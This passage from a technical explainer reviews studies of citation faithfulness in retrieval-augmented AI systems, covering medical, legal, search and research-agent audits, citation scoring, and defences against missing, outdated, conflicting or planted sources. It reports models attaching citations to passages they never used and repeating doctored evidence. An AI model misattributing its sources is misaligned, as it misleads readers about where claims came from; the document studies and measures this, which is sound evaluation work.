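| 2. The system retrieved it | The document was in the context | Whether it has any bearing on the claim | A program that matches the citation against the retrieval log |
| 3. The quoted words appear in it | The quotation is genuine | Whether the surrounding text changes its meaning | A program that matches the text exactly |
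| 4. The passage supports the claim | The claim follows from the passage | Whether the model got the claim there | A detector, with a person for unclear cases |
| 5. The model used the passage | The citation shows where the claim came from | Whether the source deserves to be relied on | An experiment that changes the documents and reruns the model |
| 6. The source is current, authoritative and applicable | It is the right source for this question | Whether even the right source is mistaken | A person, with some help from programs |

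The later checks are harder, but a citation can pass one of them and still fail an earlier one. For example, if software attaches a supporting passage after the model has answered, the citation passes the fourth check even though the passage was never in the model's context.

### What exact matching can settle

In a company's own document collection, the first check is a simple lookup. On the open web it is less trivial. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not load. They counted 3% to 13% as invented because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page from any date. (A real page that the archive never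 saved would also count as invented.)

Dead links in citations are largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link checker and let them correct their own citations. Confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Most of those pages turned out to be live.

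A working link may lead to a page that the model never received, so the second check compares the citation with the retrieval log. A match proves only that the document was available to the model. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes this point about research agents, whose records may list every action without linking any claim to its evidence.

The third check catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. "5 mg daily for adults" appears word for word in the leaflet, and it is dangerous advice for an adult with kidney disease. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in two open-source research systems that copy snippets from web pages. Using an LLM judge, they found that the full page did not support the snippet in 3.8% of cases for Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% for MS-Agent.

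### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual measures for the fourth check come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their own citations fully support, and a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to a supported sentence.

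Let s be a sentence, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(C, s) a detector that returns 1 if those passages together entail the sentence and 0 otherwise. The sentence passes on recall if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1,

meaning that the passage does not support the sentence alone and the other citations are enough without it. A citation passes on precision if its sentence passes on recall and the citation is not irrelevant.

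Suppose passage [1] is the leaflet's dosing line and passage [2] explains how to store the drug. The system gives a three-sentence answer with two citations:

| Sentence | Do its citations support it? | Does the citation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults take 5 mg daily [1]. | Yes | Yes |
| Adults with kidney disease take 2.5 mg daily [2]. | No | No |
| Take it with food. | No citation | – |
| **Score** | **Recall: 1/3 = 33%** | **Precision: 1/2 = 50%** |

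A detector that compares the answer with the whole context would pass the first two sentences, since the leaflet contains both doses. But a reader who follows the second citation finds storage instructions. Changing that [2] to [1] raises recall to 67% and precision to 100%. The answer still contains the unsupported advice about food, which doesn't affect precision because it has no citation.

Under the definition of "irrelevant", citations that support a claim only in combination also count as relevant. If one citation supports the adult dose and another supports the instruction to halve it in kidney disease, removing either would leave "2.5 mg" unsupported.

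Both measures are affected by errors in the detector behind φ. Gao and colleagues used an NLI model with 11 billion parameters as that detector. Useless answers can also score well on both measures. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top retrieved passage and citing it gets an almost perfect citation score, which is why ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately.

### Medical answers

SourceCheckup automatically tests whether medical answers match their sources. It generates health questions, splits each model's answer into statements and has GPT-4 check the statements against the cited pages. The first version, in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), agreed with the consensus of three US physicians 88% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports that this first evaluation covered five models, 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of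 statements and sources.

Without web access, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro produced valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, so it passed the first check, but nearly half of its answers failed the fourth because they contained something that the cited pages did not support.

The final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support, and again nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

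These two figures suggest that the failures cluster. If an answer had five statements and each failed independently 30% of the time, 83% of answers would contain a failure, not half. Apparently some answers are well sourced throughout and others are poorly sourced in several places, which is useful when deciding what to send to a reviewer. But the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

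### AI search

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, produced very different figures for unsupported claims. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models and makes its own hallucination detector, carried out one at the request of the *New York Times*. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reported the other in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

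| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Difficult factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA | Trending US searches |
| Period | Early 2026, with Gemini 3 | March 13 to April 21, 2026, with a custom Gemini model |
| Text that counted as the source | The fragments that Google's citations pointed to | Full text of the cited pages, except social media |
| Answers that were correct | 91% | Not measured |
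| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |

Oumi scored accuracy and support separately, and 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question, while "fully supported" covers every claim in the overview, so one unsupported detail was enough for an overview with a correct answer to fail on support. Accuracy had improved since an earlier round with Gemini 2, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

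The gap between 33% and 11% is probably due in large part to differences in the text each team checked. A claim missing from the highlighted fragment might still appear elsewhere on the page. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any of the overview's cited pages supported it, and the typical overview cited eight. Their figure is closer to what a reader could confirm by patiently reading the cited pages, while Oumi's is closer to what a reader finds by clicking the highlighted text. The questions and detectors also differed, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

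Both figures have other weaknesses. Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent ordinary searches and contains wrong answers. Oumi checked its detector by hand on only a small sample. Xu and colleagues validated their detector more thoroughly, and it matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims. But when their software split a sample of overviews into claims, it missed about 17% of the facts. They also left out YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, three of the five sites Google cited most, so a claim that relied on a video may have counted as unsupported.

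Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims against the pages they cited. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with one another about 1.4%, and did not mention another 7.0%. The cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary search results next to them, but a site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim. A summary can misreport a Reuters article as easily as a blog post, so choosing more credible sources would not solve the problem.

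### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
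| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

A reader who spot-checks GPT-5.4's links will almost always find a live page on the right subject, yet fewer than half of the citations support the claim. (Onweller and colleagues call the last column "Fact Check", but it measures support, not truth.)

Citation support got worse as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Their scoring method may have contributed, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer research produces longer passages with one citation at the end,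 more sentences will be marked unsupported because they are checked against a source that was not intended for them. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer versions may score differently.

Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors begin. In the systems they tested, some agents search and take notes, and an *orchestrator* combines the notes into a report. In AI-Q, one of these systems, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that had none. In those cases, the claim followed from the agent's notes, but the reader couldn't trace it all the way to the source.

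Based on these results, the same study tried telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose by five percentage points. The breakdown of errors is approximate because the automated judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

### Citations added after the fact

A model may know an answer from training, write it down, and then attach a passage that seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. By their definition, a citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also influenced it. (This is narrower than the faithfulness of an answer, which requires only that the context support it.)

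Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each statement. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written with documents (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

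When a model cites sources as it writes, nobody can tell from the answer whether it used them. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had attached a citation to, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should have no reason to cite this one, because the added phrase states no fact.

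When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The model cited it in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else. The original phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the 12% figure counts only those answers.

The 57% figure comes from one model and one dataset. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

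With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on RAGTruth. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, so such rewards apparently don't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the planted words, which showed that this kind of test can easily mislead. They planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, then counted citations of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model already cited. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations only for the selected phrase, which should avoid this problem.

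A moved citation shows that matching words can determine which source the model cites. It doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the Ledger article and then given the wrong citation number. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source, either. Khan and Bhuyan's summary that about one citation in seven is unfaithful therefore slightly overstates what the test shows.

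For a reader checking a single answer, the fourth check matters more than the fifth. If the passage supports the claim, the reader can rely on the passage, however the model produced the claim. The fifth check is more useful for testing a system before release. An operator can change the kidney dose in a test copy of the leaflet from 2.5 mg to 3 mg and ask the question again. If the model still answers "2.5 mg" and cites the leaflet, it is not using the leaflet, and its answers will probably not reflect real updates either.

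### Is it the right source?

The clearest example of why the last check is separate comes from law. Asked a test question about abortion law, LexisNexis's research tool cited a real case that no court had overturned. But that case described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since abandoned. The link worked and the case did discuss the standard, but the answer was wrong.

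Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report this example alongside a test of three commercial tools on 202 legal questions. They call an answer *misgrounded* if it cites a source for a key claim but misinterprets that source or cites one that does not apply. An answer that cites a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded even if it describes the ruling accurately. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or misgrounded.

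| Tool | Tested | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March 22 – April 22, 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March 22 – April 22, 2024 | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | May 23–27, 2024 | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The range of 17% to 33% thus includes false statements as well as bad citations. About a third of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases or recent changes in the law, which are hard for a retriever. But the tools also made many errors on general legal research. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, and on a sample of 48, a separate grader reached the same verdict 85% of the time.

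Some of the errors would be hard for any detector to catch from a short passage. Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. A chunk of *Lopez* that summarizes the older rule could fully support the answer even if the overruling appears pages later.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and omits cases that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removes the citation but leaves the bad claim in the answer, so a citation check has nothing to examine.

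These results describe products from spring 2024 and do not cover the second-generation version that LexisNexis released soon after the test. Anyone choosing a legal tool now should test the current version on questions from their own practice.

Programs can help with the last check by comparing dates or looking up whether a newer document has replaced an old one. *SourceBench* (2026) also uses a language model, guided by human-labeled examples, to rate web sources from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether their claims can be verified. A search system can use these scores to rank poor websites lower, but a high score doesn't show that a website applies to a particular patient or court.

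Another approach is to choose the sources before anyone asks a question. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a World Bank assistant that answers only from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports and cites the exact page. Users then know where the evidence comes from and who is responsible for it. A policy adviser still has to judge whether a ten-year-old report on schools in one country applies to schools in another.

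## What happens when the sources are incomplete, outdated or wrong?

Even a perfect faithfulness detector passes a false answer when the context is false, as in the outdated leaflet example. It will pass "2.5 mg in kidney disease" after the manufacturer has cut that dose to 1 mg. It will also pass "Adults take 5 mg daily" when the retriever has returned only the adult half of the leaflet. That answer could mislead a user who has kidney disease but doesn't think to mention it.

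The table gives an example of each of five faults.

| Fault | Context and answer | What a detector sees | What could reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Only the first half of the leaflet; "Adults take 5 mg daily" | Full support | Retrieving the rest of the leaflet, or a list of points that every dosing answer must cover |
| Outdated version | Last year's leaflet; "2.5 mg in kidney disease" | Full support | A register of current versions |
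| Wrong entity or population | A line from a similarly named drug's leaflet; "10 mg daily" | Full support, if the line doesn't name the drug | The drug and patient group, stored with every chunk |
| Conflicting sources | Last year's leaflet and this year's; "2.5 mg in kidney disease" | Support in one document, contradiction in the other | A separate check against each document |
| Planted falsehood | A doctored leaflet; "25 mg daily" | Full support | The manufacturer's original |

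Only the conflict is visible in the context. The other four checks need information from outside it.

### Missing evidence

A system can check for gaps before it answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The reader may need to combine facts, but must not need to assume a missing connection between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

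The definition deliberately allows A′ to be false, because nobody has the true answer when the system runs the check. Last year's leaflet is therefore sufficient context for the kidney dose, even if the dose has since changed. Half a leaflet is sufficient for "What is the adult dose?", and a rater might also accept it for the kidney question, because the adult dose could seem to cover adults with kidney disease.

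To automate the check, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88%. It reads a long context in chunks and accepts the context if any one chunk is enough, so it can wrongly reject evidence that spans two chunks.

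In tests with the rater, models from 2024 declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. The models also made mistakes when the documents contained enough information to answer, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented those mistakes.

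Leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, so refusing all such questions would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the rater's rating and the model's confidence together to decide when the model should answer. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

Many real questions have several parts, and the documents cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with 30 cases. In one, an applicant asks a university about degree requirements, English scores and grades, but the reference text doesn't cover grades. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps from its own knowledge. With one added instruction to answer only from the material and name any gap, it filled none. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%.

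So the gap-filling depended mostly on the instructions, at least in this small pilot. Some answers still made the source sound firmer than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Haiku, judging its own answers, found such additions in 2% of the covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17%.

A faithfulness score can also penalize a model for admitting that it lacks information. Mohammadi ran Ragas on 20 hand-checked responses, and all 20 scored below 1, including five in which Mohammadi found no unsupported claims. Ragas had counted sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported statements. An operator who released only answers with a perfect Ragas score would block answers that admit missing information.

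Detectors that use a model's activations also have trouble with incomplete evidence. Yu and colleagues tested LatentAudit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. When the evidence was on topic but incomplete, LatentAudit ranked a supported answer as safer than an unsupported one in 82% to 86% of pairs. With contradictory evidence, it did so in about 99%.

None of this catches an answer that leaves out an exception the user didn't ask about. Measuring omissions requires a complete list of the facts that matter. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, got one from Formula 1 race data, where software can work out every fact relevant to a decision. A pharmacist could write a similar list for dosing answers, with items such as kidney disease, pregnancy and other drugs, but most document collections have no such list.

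### Right answers without support

A model may answer correctly from insufficient context by guessing, which works half the time on yes-or-no questions, or by recalling the answer from training. It may also combine the context with what it learned in training. One of Joren and colleagues' examples was a question about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in a television series. The context listed actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to make that connection from its training.

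Ordinary accuracy scores give full credit for all of these. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, present a Bayesian model of RAG evaluation that separates being correct from behaving properly. It has four variables, each 0 or 1:

- R = 1 if the retrieved text contains everything needed to answer
- A = 1 if the language model abstains
- T = 1 if the answer is correct
- G = 1 if the language model behaved properly

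The first three follow the order of events in the system:

P(R, A, T) = P(R) · P(A | R) · P(T | A, R).

A fixed rule then determines G. G is 1 if the evidence was incomplete and the model abstained (R = 0, A = 1), or if the evidence was complete and the model answered correctly (R = 1, A = 0, T = 1). A correct answer from incomplete evidence gets G = 0. Because the method is Bayesian, it also gives a range of plausible values for each probability and can use examples with some labels missing.

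One test used 10,000 HotpotQA questions and a hybrid retriever, which combines keyword and vector search. R was 1 only if the retriever found both paragraphs listed for the question.

| | Apertus 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Abstained when evidence was incomplete | 3.9% | 46.3% |
| Abstained when evidence was complete | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Answers correct when evidence was incomplete | 25.8% | 45.6% |
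| Answers correct when evidence was complete | 51.9% | 67.8% |
| **Correct overall** | **30.4%** | **32.9%** |
| **Proper behavior overall** | **13.8%** | **50.3%** |

Qwen and Apertus are nearly tied on accuracy, but Qwen behaved properly more than three times as often, almost entirely because it had more proper abstentions. These make up 37% of Qwen's cases (0.793 × 0.463) and 3% of Apertus's. Correct answers from complete evidence make up only 14% of Qwen's cases and 11% of Apertus's.

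Only 35% of Apertus's correct answers and 41% of Qwen's came with complete evidence, meaning both paragraphs that the labels list for the question. The published rates for partial retrieval imply that another 56% and 54% came with one of the two paragraphs, and only 9% and 5% with neither. A few of the answers with one paragraph may have had enough evidence, because the labels don't show whether both paragraphs were necessary.

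The absolute figures are weak evidence of how a modern commercial system would perform, because both models are small and the scoring required an exact match, including capitalization. An automatic rater would also have overstated how well retrieval worked. GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence as sufficient for 31% of the questions, but the evidence was complete for only 21%.

The rule for G assumes that the evidence is true. If a sufficiency rater supplied R, a model that faithfully repeated last year's kidney dose from the leaflet would get R = 1, A = 0 and T = 0, so G would be 0 even though the error was in the leaflet and not the model.

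### Passages about the wrong thing

A passage about the wrong drug or patients can closely resemble the question, and an answer based on it can still be faithful to that passage. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that even a simple system can get a high faithfulness score while citing the wrong sources.

The most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check a conventional RAG system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. For each question, the team listed the facts an adequate answer must contain. The experts made 80,482 judgments about which passages contained those facts, which passages the models cited, and what the answers included.

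Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the required facts. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. All the passages together covered 40.7% of the required facts.

The models then made poor use of the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages and Llama 3.1 8B cited 27.4%. For each model, fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. In one case, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

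Adding documents made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts rated as factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Llama's share fell only from 39.5% to 38.5%, but its answers left out more. When the retriever missed a required fact, Llama included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it had no documents. The irrelevant passages apparently led Llama to omit facts it would otherwise have included. Such omissions are hard to notice because the rest of the answer reads well.

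GPT-4o's statements were almost as likely to be factual when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). Checking whether the answers were true would therefore hardly reveal that most of the citations were useless.

Conventional retrieval also hurt GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o, lowering its scores by 2.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and 5.0 on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues then had the models reason about each question before searching and used a trained filter to remove irrelevant passages. With both changes, all nine models they tested did better than with conventional retrieval, but GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower than it did without documents. Even with the filter, 36% of the passages that Llama cited in a follow-up check were irrelevant.

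These tests probably understate the value of retrieval, because exams and published cases cover established medicine that a strong model has already learned. The model may not have learned a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol. It is therefore worth running the same model with and without the documents on one's own questions, and keeping the drug, patient group and document title attached to each chunk so that a mismatch is visible.

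### Outdated versions

On the open web, new facts appear while old pages stay online. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions with fast-changing answers. Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search.

When an answer was wrong, the team checked whether the search had found the necessary pages, then reran the model with those pages alone. Most failures came after retrieval. Of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, 89% involved a mistake in using the evidence and 28% involved a mistake in finding it, with some involving both. The model could usually answer from the right pages alone but went wrong when other pages were present.

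To find out which pages did the damage, the team built fixed sets of documents. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave these results:

| Documents added to the right ones | Correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 15.3 |
| The same, plus republished and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 27.8 |
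| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 36.8 |

Outdated pages alone did the least harm, probably because a model can trust the newest one. This doesn't work when the newest page answers a different question. For example, a model asked who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year may find a recent page about which *artist* has won the most, although sound engineers who worked on the albums have won more.

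A document's date helps only if it is the right date for the facts in it. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. A company can do better than the open web by recording when each document took effect and which document replaced it, then searching only current versions by default. Test questions need the same upkeep. In Hu and colleagues' test set, 86% of the errors in the reference answers arose because the world or the source page had changed since the answers were written.

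### Sources that conflict

If the retriever returns both last year's leaflet and this year's, many detectors still miss an outdated claim, even though the context contains all the evidence needed to spot it. FActScore and similar metrics count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so "2.5 mg in kidney disease" passes because the old leaflet supports it.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead check each claim against every document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. One of their two scores is the share of claims with both support and contradiction. The other measures how one-sided the evidence is. For a claim with D⁺ supporting and D⁻ contradicting documents, it is

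D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻),

averaged over all claims, and lower is better. With one copy of each leaflet, "2.5 mg" scores 1/2. An answer that gives both doses and names the edition each comes from would score 0, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

Current models seem quite capable of finding such conflicts. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method labeled 93% of 2,293 claims correctly. In a sample of 50 of its apparent errors, 28 were mistakes in the reference labels.

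Deciding which source is right is harder, and counting documents can favor the wrong answer. Suppose the folder holds nine copies of last year's leaflet and one of this year's. The outdated "2.5 mg" now scores 1/10 and the correct "1 mg" scores 9/10, so a system that preferred the lower score would choose the outdated dose. Removing duplicates and comparing dates would help here. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) detects conflicts automatically and leaves the choice to a person.

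Models' answers don't reliably mention conflicts between sources unless prompted. On 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-mini's answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Prompts asking for balance lowered that share only to 50%. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found large differences between models when sources contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and declined to answer, while many other models relied on a single source.

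Conflicts between sources are common enough to plan for. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about a quarter of open-domain questions led to contradictory evidence, even when the question was unambiguous.

### Planted falsehoods

Someone may also put false text where the retriever will find it. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a finding that small changes to numbers mislead models more reliably than implausible ones. For example, a leaflet that gives 3 mg instead of 2.5 mg would probably be more likely to mislead a model than one that gives 25 mg.

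Telling a model to abstain when the context is insufficient offers limited protection. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models the same questions under different conditions. When the passages lacked the answer, models given this instruction answered 1% of the questions or fewer. When one passage contained a plausible but false answer, the context did provide enough information to answer. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those replies repeated the falsehood.

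Setiawan also tried comparing either the model's answer or the passages with what the model would say from memory. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly when given good passages and the plain instruction.

| Method | Answered despite false evidence | Correct answers lost when evidence was good |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | – |
| Abstain if the answer differs from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
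| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Both checks stop most of the false answers, but few operators would accept the tradeoff. The checks also work against the purpose of RAG, which is to supply facts that the model didn't learn in training. If the manufacturer cuts the kidney dose to 1 mg but the model learned 2.5 mg, either check could reject the correct new leaflet. Neither check flags a false answer that matches what the model learned.

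The models in that study had at most 8 billion parameters, but bad sources can also mislead larger and newer ones. In Hu and colleagues' test, republished and fabricated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score far more than outdated pages did, even when the model could see their suspicious web addresses. The model relied heavily on those addresses. Swapping the addresses of good and bad pages, without changing the text, lowered its score by 23.6 points.

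A model recovered part of the lost accuracy when it was asked to judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% with the addresses visible and from 34.0% to 43.1% without them. On the documents without planted falsehoods, the same step lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%.

### Looking for what the context lacks

The system can run a second search for evidence against its draft answer. After drafting "2.5 mg", it might search for dose changes, warnings and withdrawals for the same drug. That could turn up the new leaflet or the missing exception, and checking each document separately would then expose the conflict. Liu and colleagues fed detected conflicts back to the model and got more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Setiawan suggested a second, independent retrieval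 as a better reference point than the model's memory but did not test one.

The second search is of little use unless it covers different documents. Searching the same folder again can find a passage that the first search missed, but it can't find information that the folder doesn't contain.

Choosing the documents in advance, as the World Bank does for its assistant, is the strongest defense against doctored text, because an outsider's leaflet never enters the collection. It does much less to keep the documents current. Someone has to replace the old leaflet with the new one on the day the new one takes effect. Until then, the system will keep answering "2.5 mg" with a genuine citation, and the answer will pass the detector's check.

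## What do statistical guarantees of factuality cover?

A detector's benchmark error rates may not hold for a particular system, so *conformal filtering* sets the detector's threshold using a sample of that system's own answers. The operator chooses an error level, such as 10%, and the method removes low-scoring claims, with a mathematical guarantee that at most 10% of filtered answers contain a false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method, adapting an older statistical technique called conformal prediction.

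The proof is sound, but it uses a narrower definition of "false" than most users would expect, and an answer with all its content removed counts as a success.

### Setting the threshold

The method has five steps:

1. Collect calibration questions, split the system's answers into atomic claims, and label each claim as factual or not.
2. Have a detector score every claim, with higher scores for claims more likely to be factual.
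3. For each question, find the lowest threshold that leaves only factual claims when the filter keeps everything scoring above it.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error level and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Split and score each new answer in the same way, remove the claims that do not score above the chosen threshold, and merge the rest into an answer.

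Suppose one of the calibration answers is about the leaflet ("5 mg daily for adults; 2.5 mg in kidney disease") and gets these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Adults take 5 mg daily. | 0.92 | Factual |
| Adults with kidney disease take 5 mg daily. | 0.71 | Not factual |
| Adults with kidney disease take the drug every day. | 0.55 | Factual |

The lowest safe threshold for this question is 0.71, the score of the false claim. It also removes the third claim, which is true.

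With 99 calibration questions and an error level of 10%, the filter uses the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds, because ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. This threshold removes every false claim from 90 of the calibration answers and leaves at least one in each of the other nine. If the threshold is 0.80, a live answer keeps only the claims that score above 0.80.

The proof treats the live question as the hundredth. It has a lowest safe threshold too, although nobody knows it because nobody has labeled the claims. If the 100 questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the live question's threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and in that case a filter set at 0.80 removes every false claim. In general,

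1 − α ≤ P(every retained claim is factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two thresholds are equal.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however good or bad the scores are. Even random scores would satisfy it, but the filter would have to delete far more claims. Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further answers from GPT-4. In a test on 50 biographies, filtering by these scores raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

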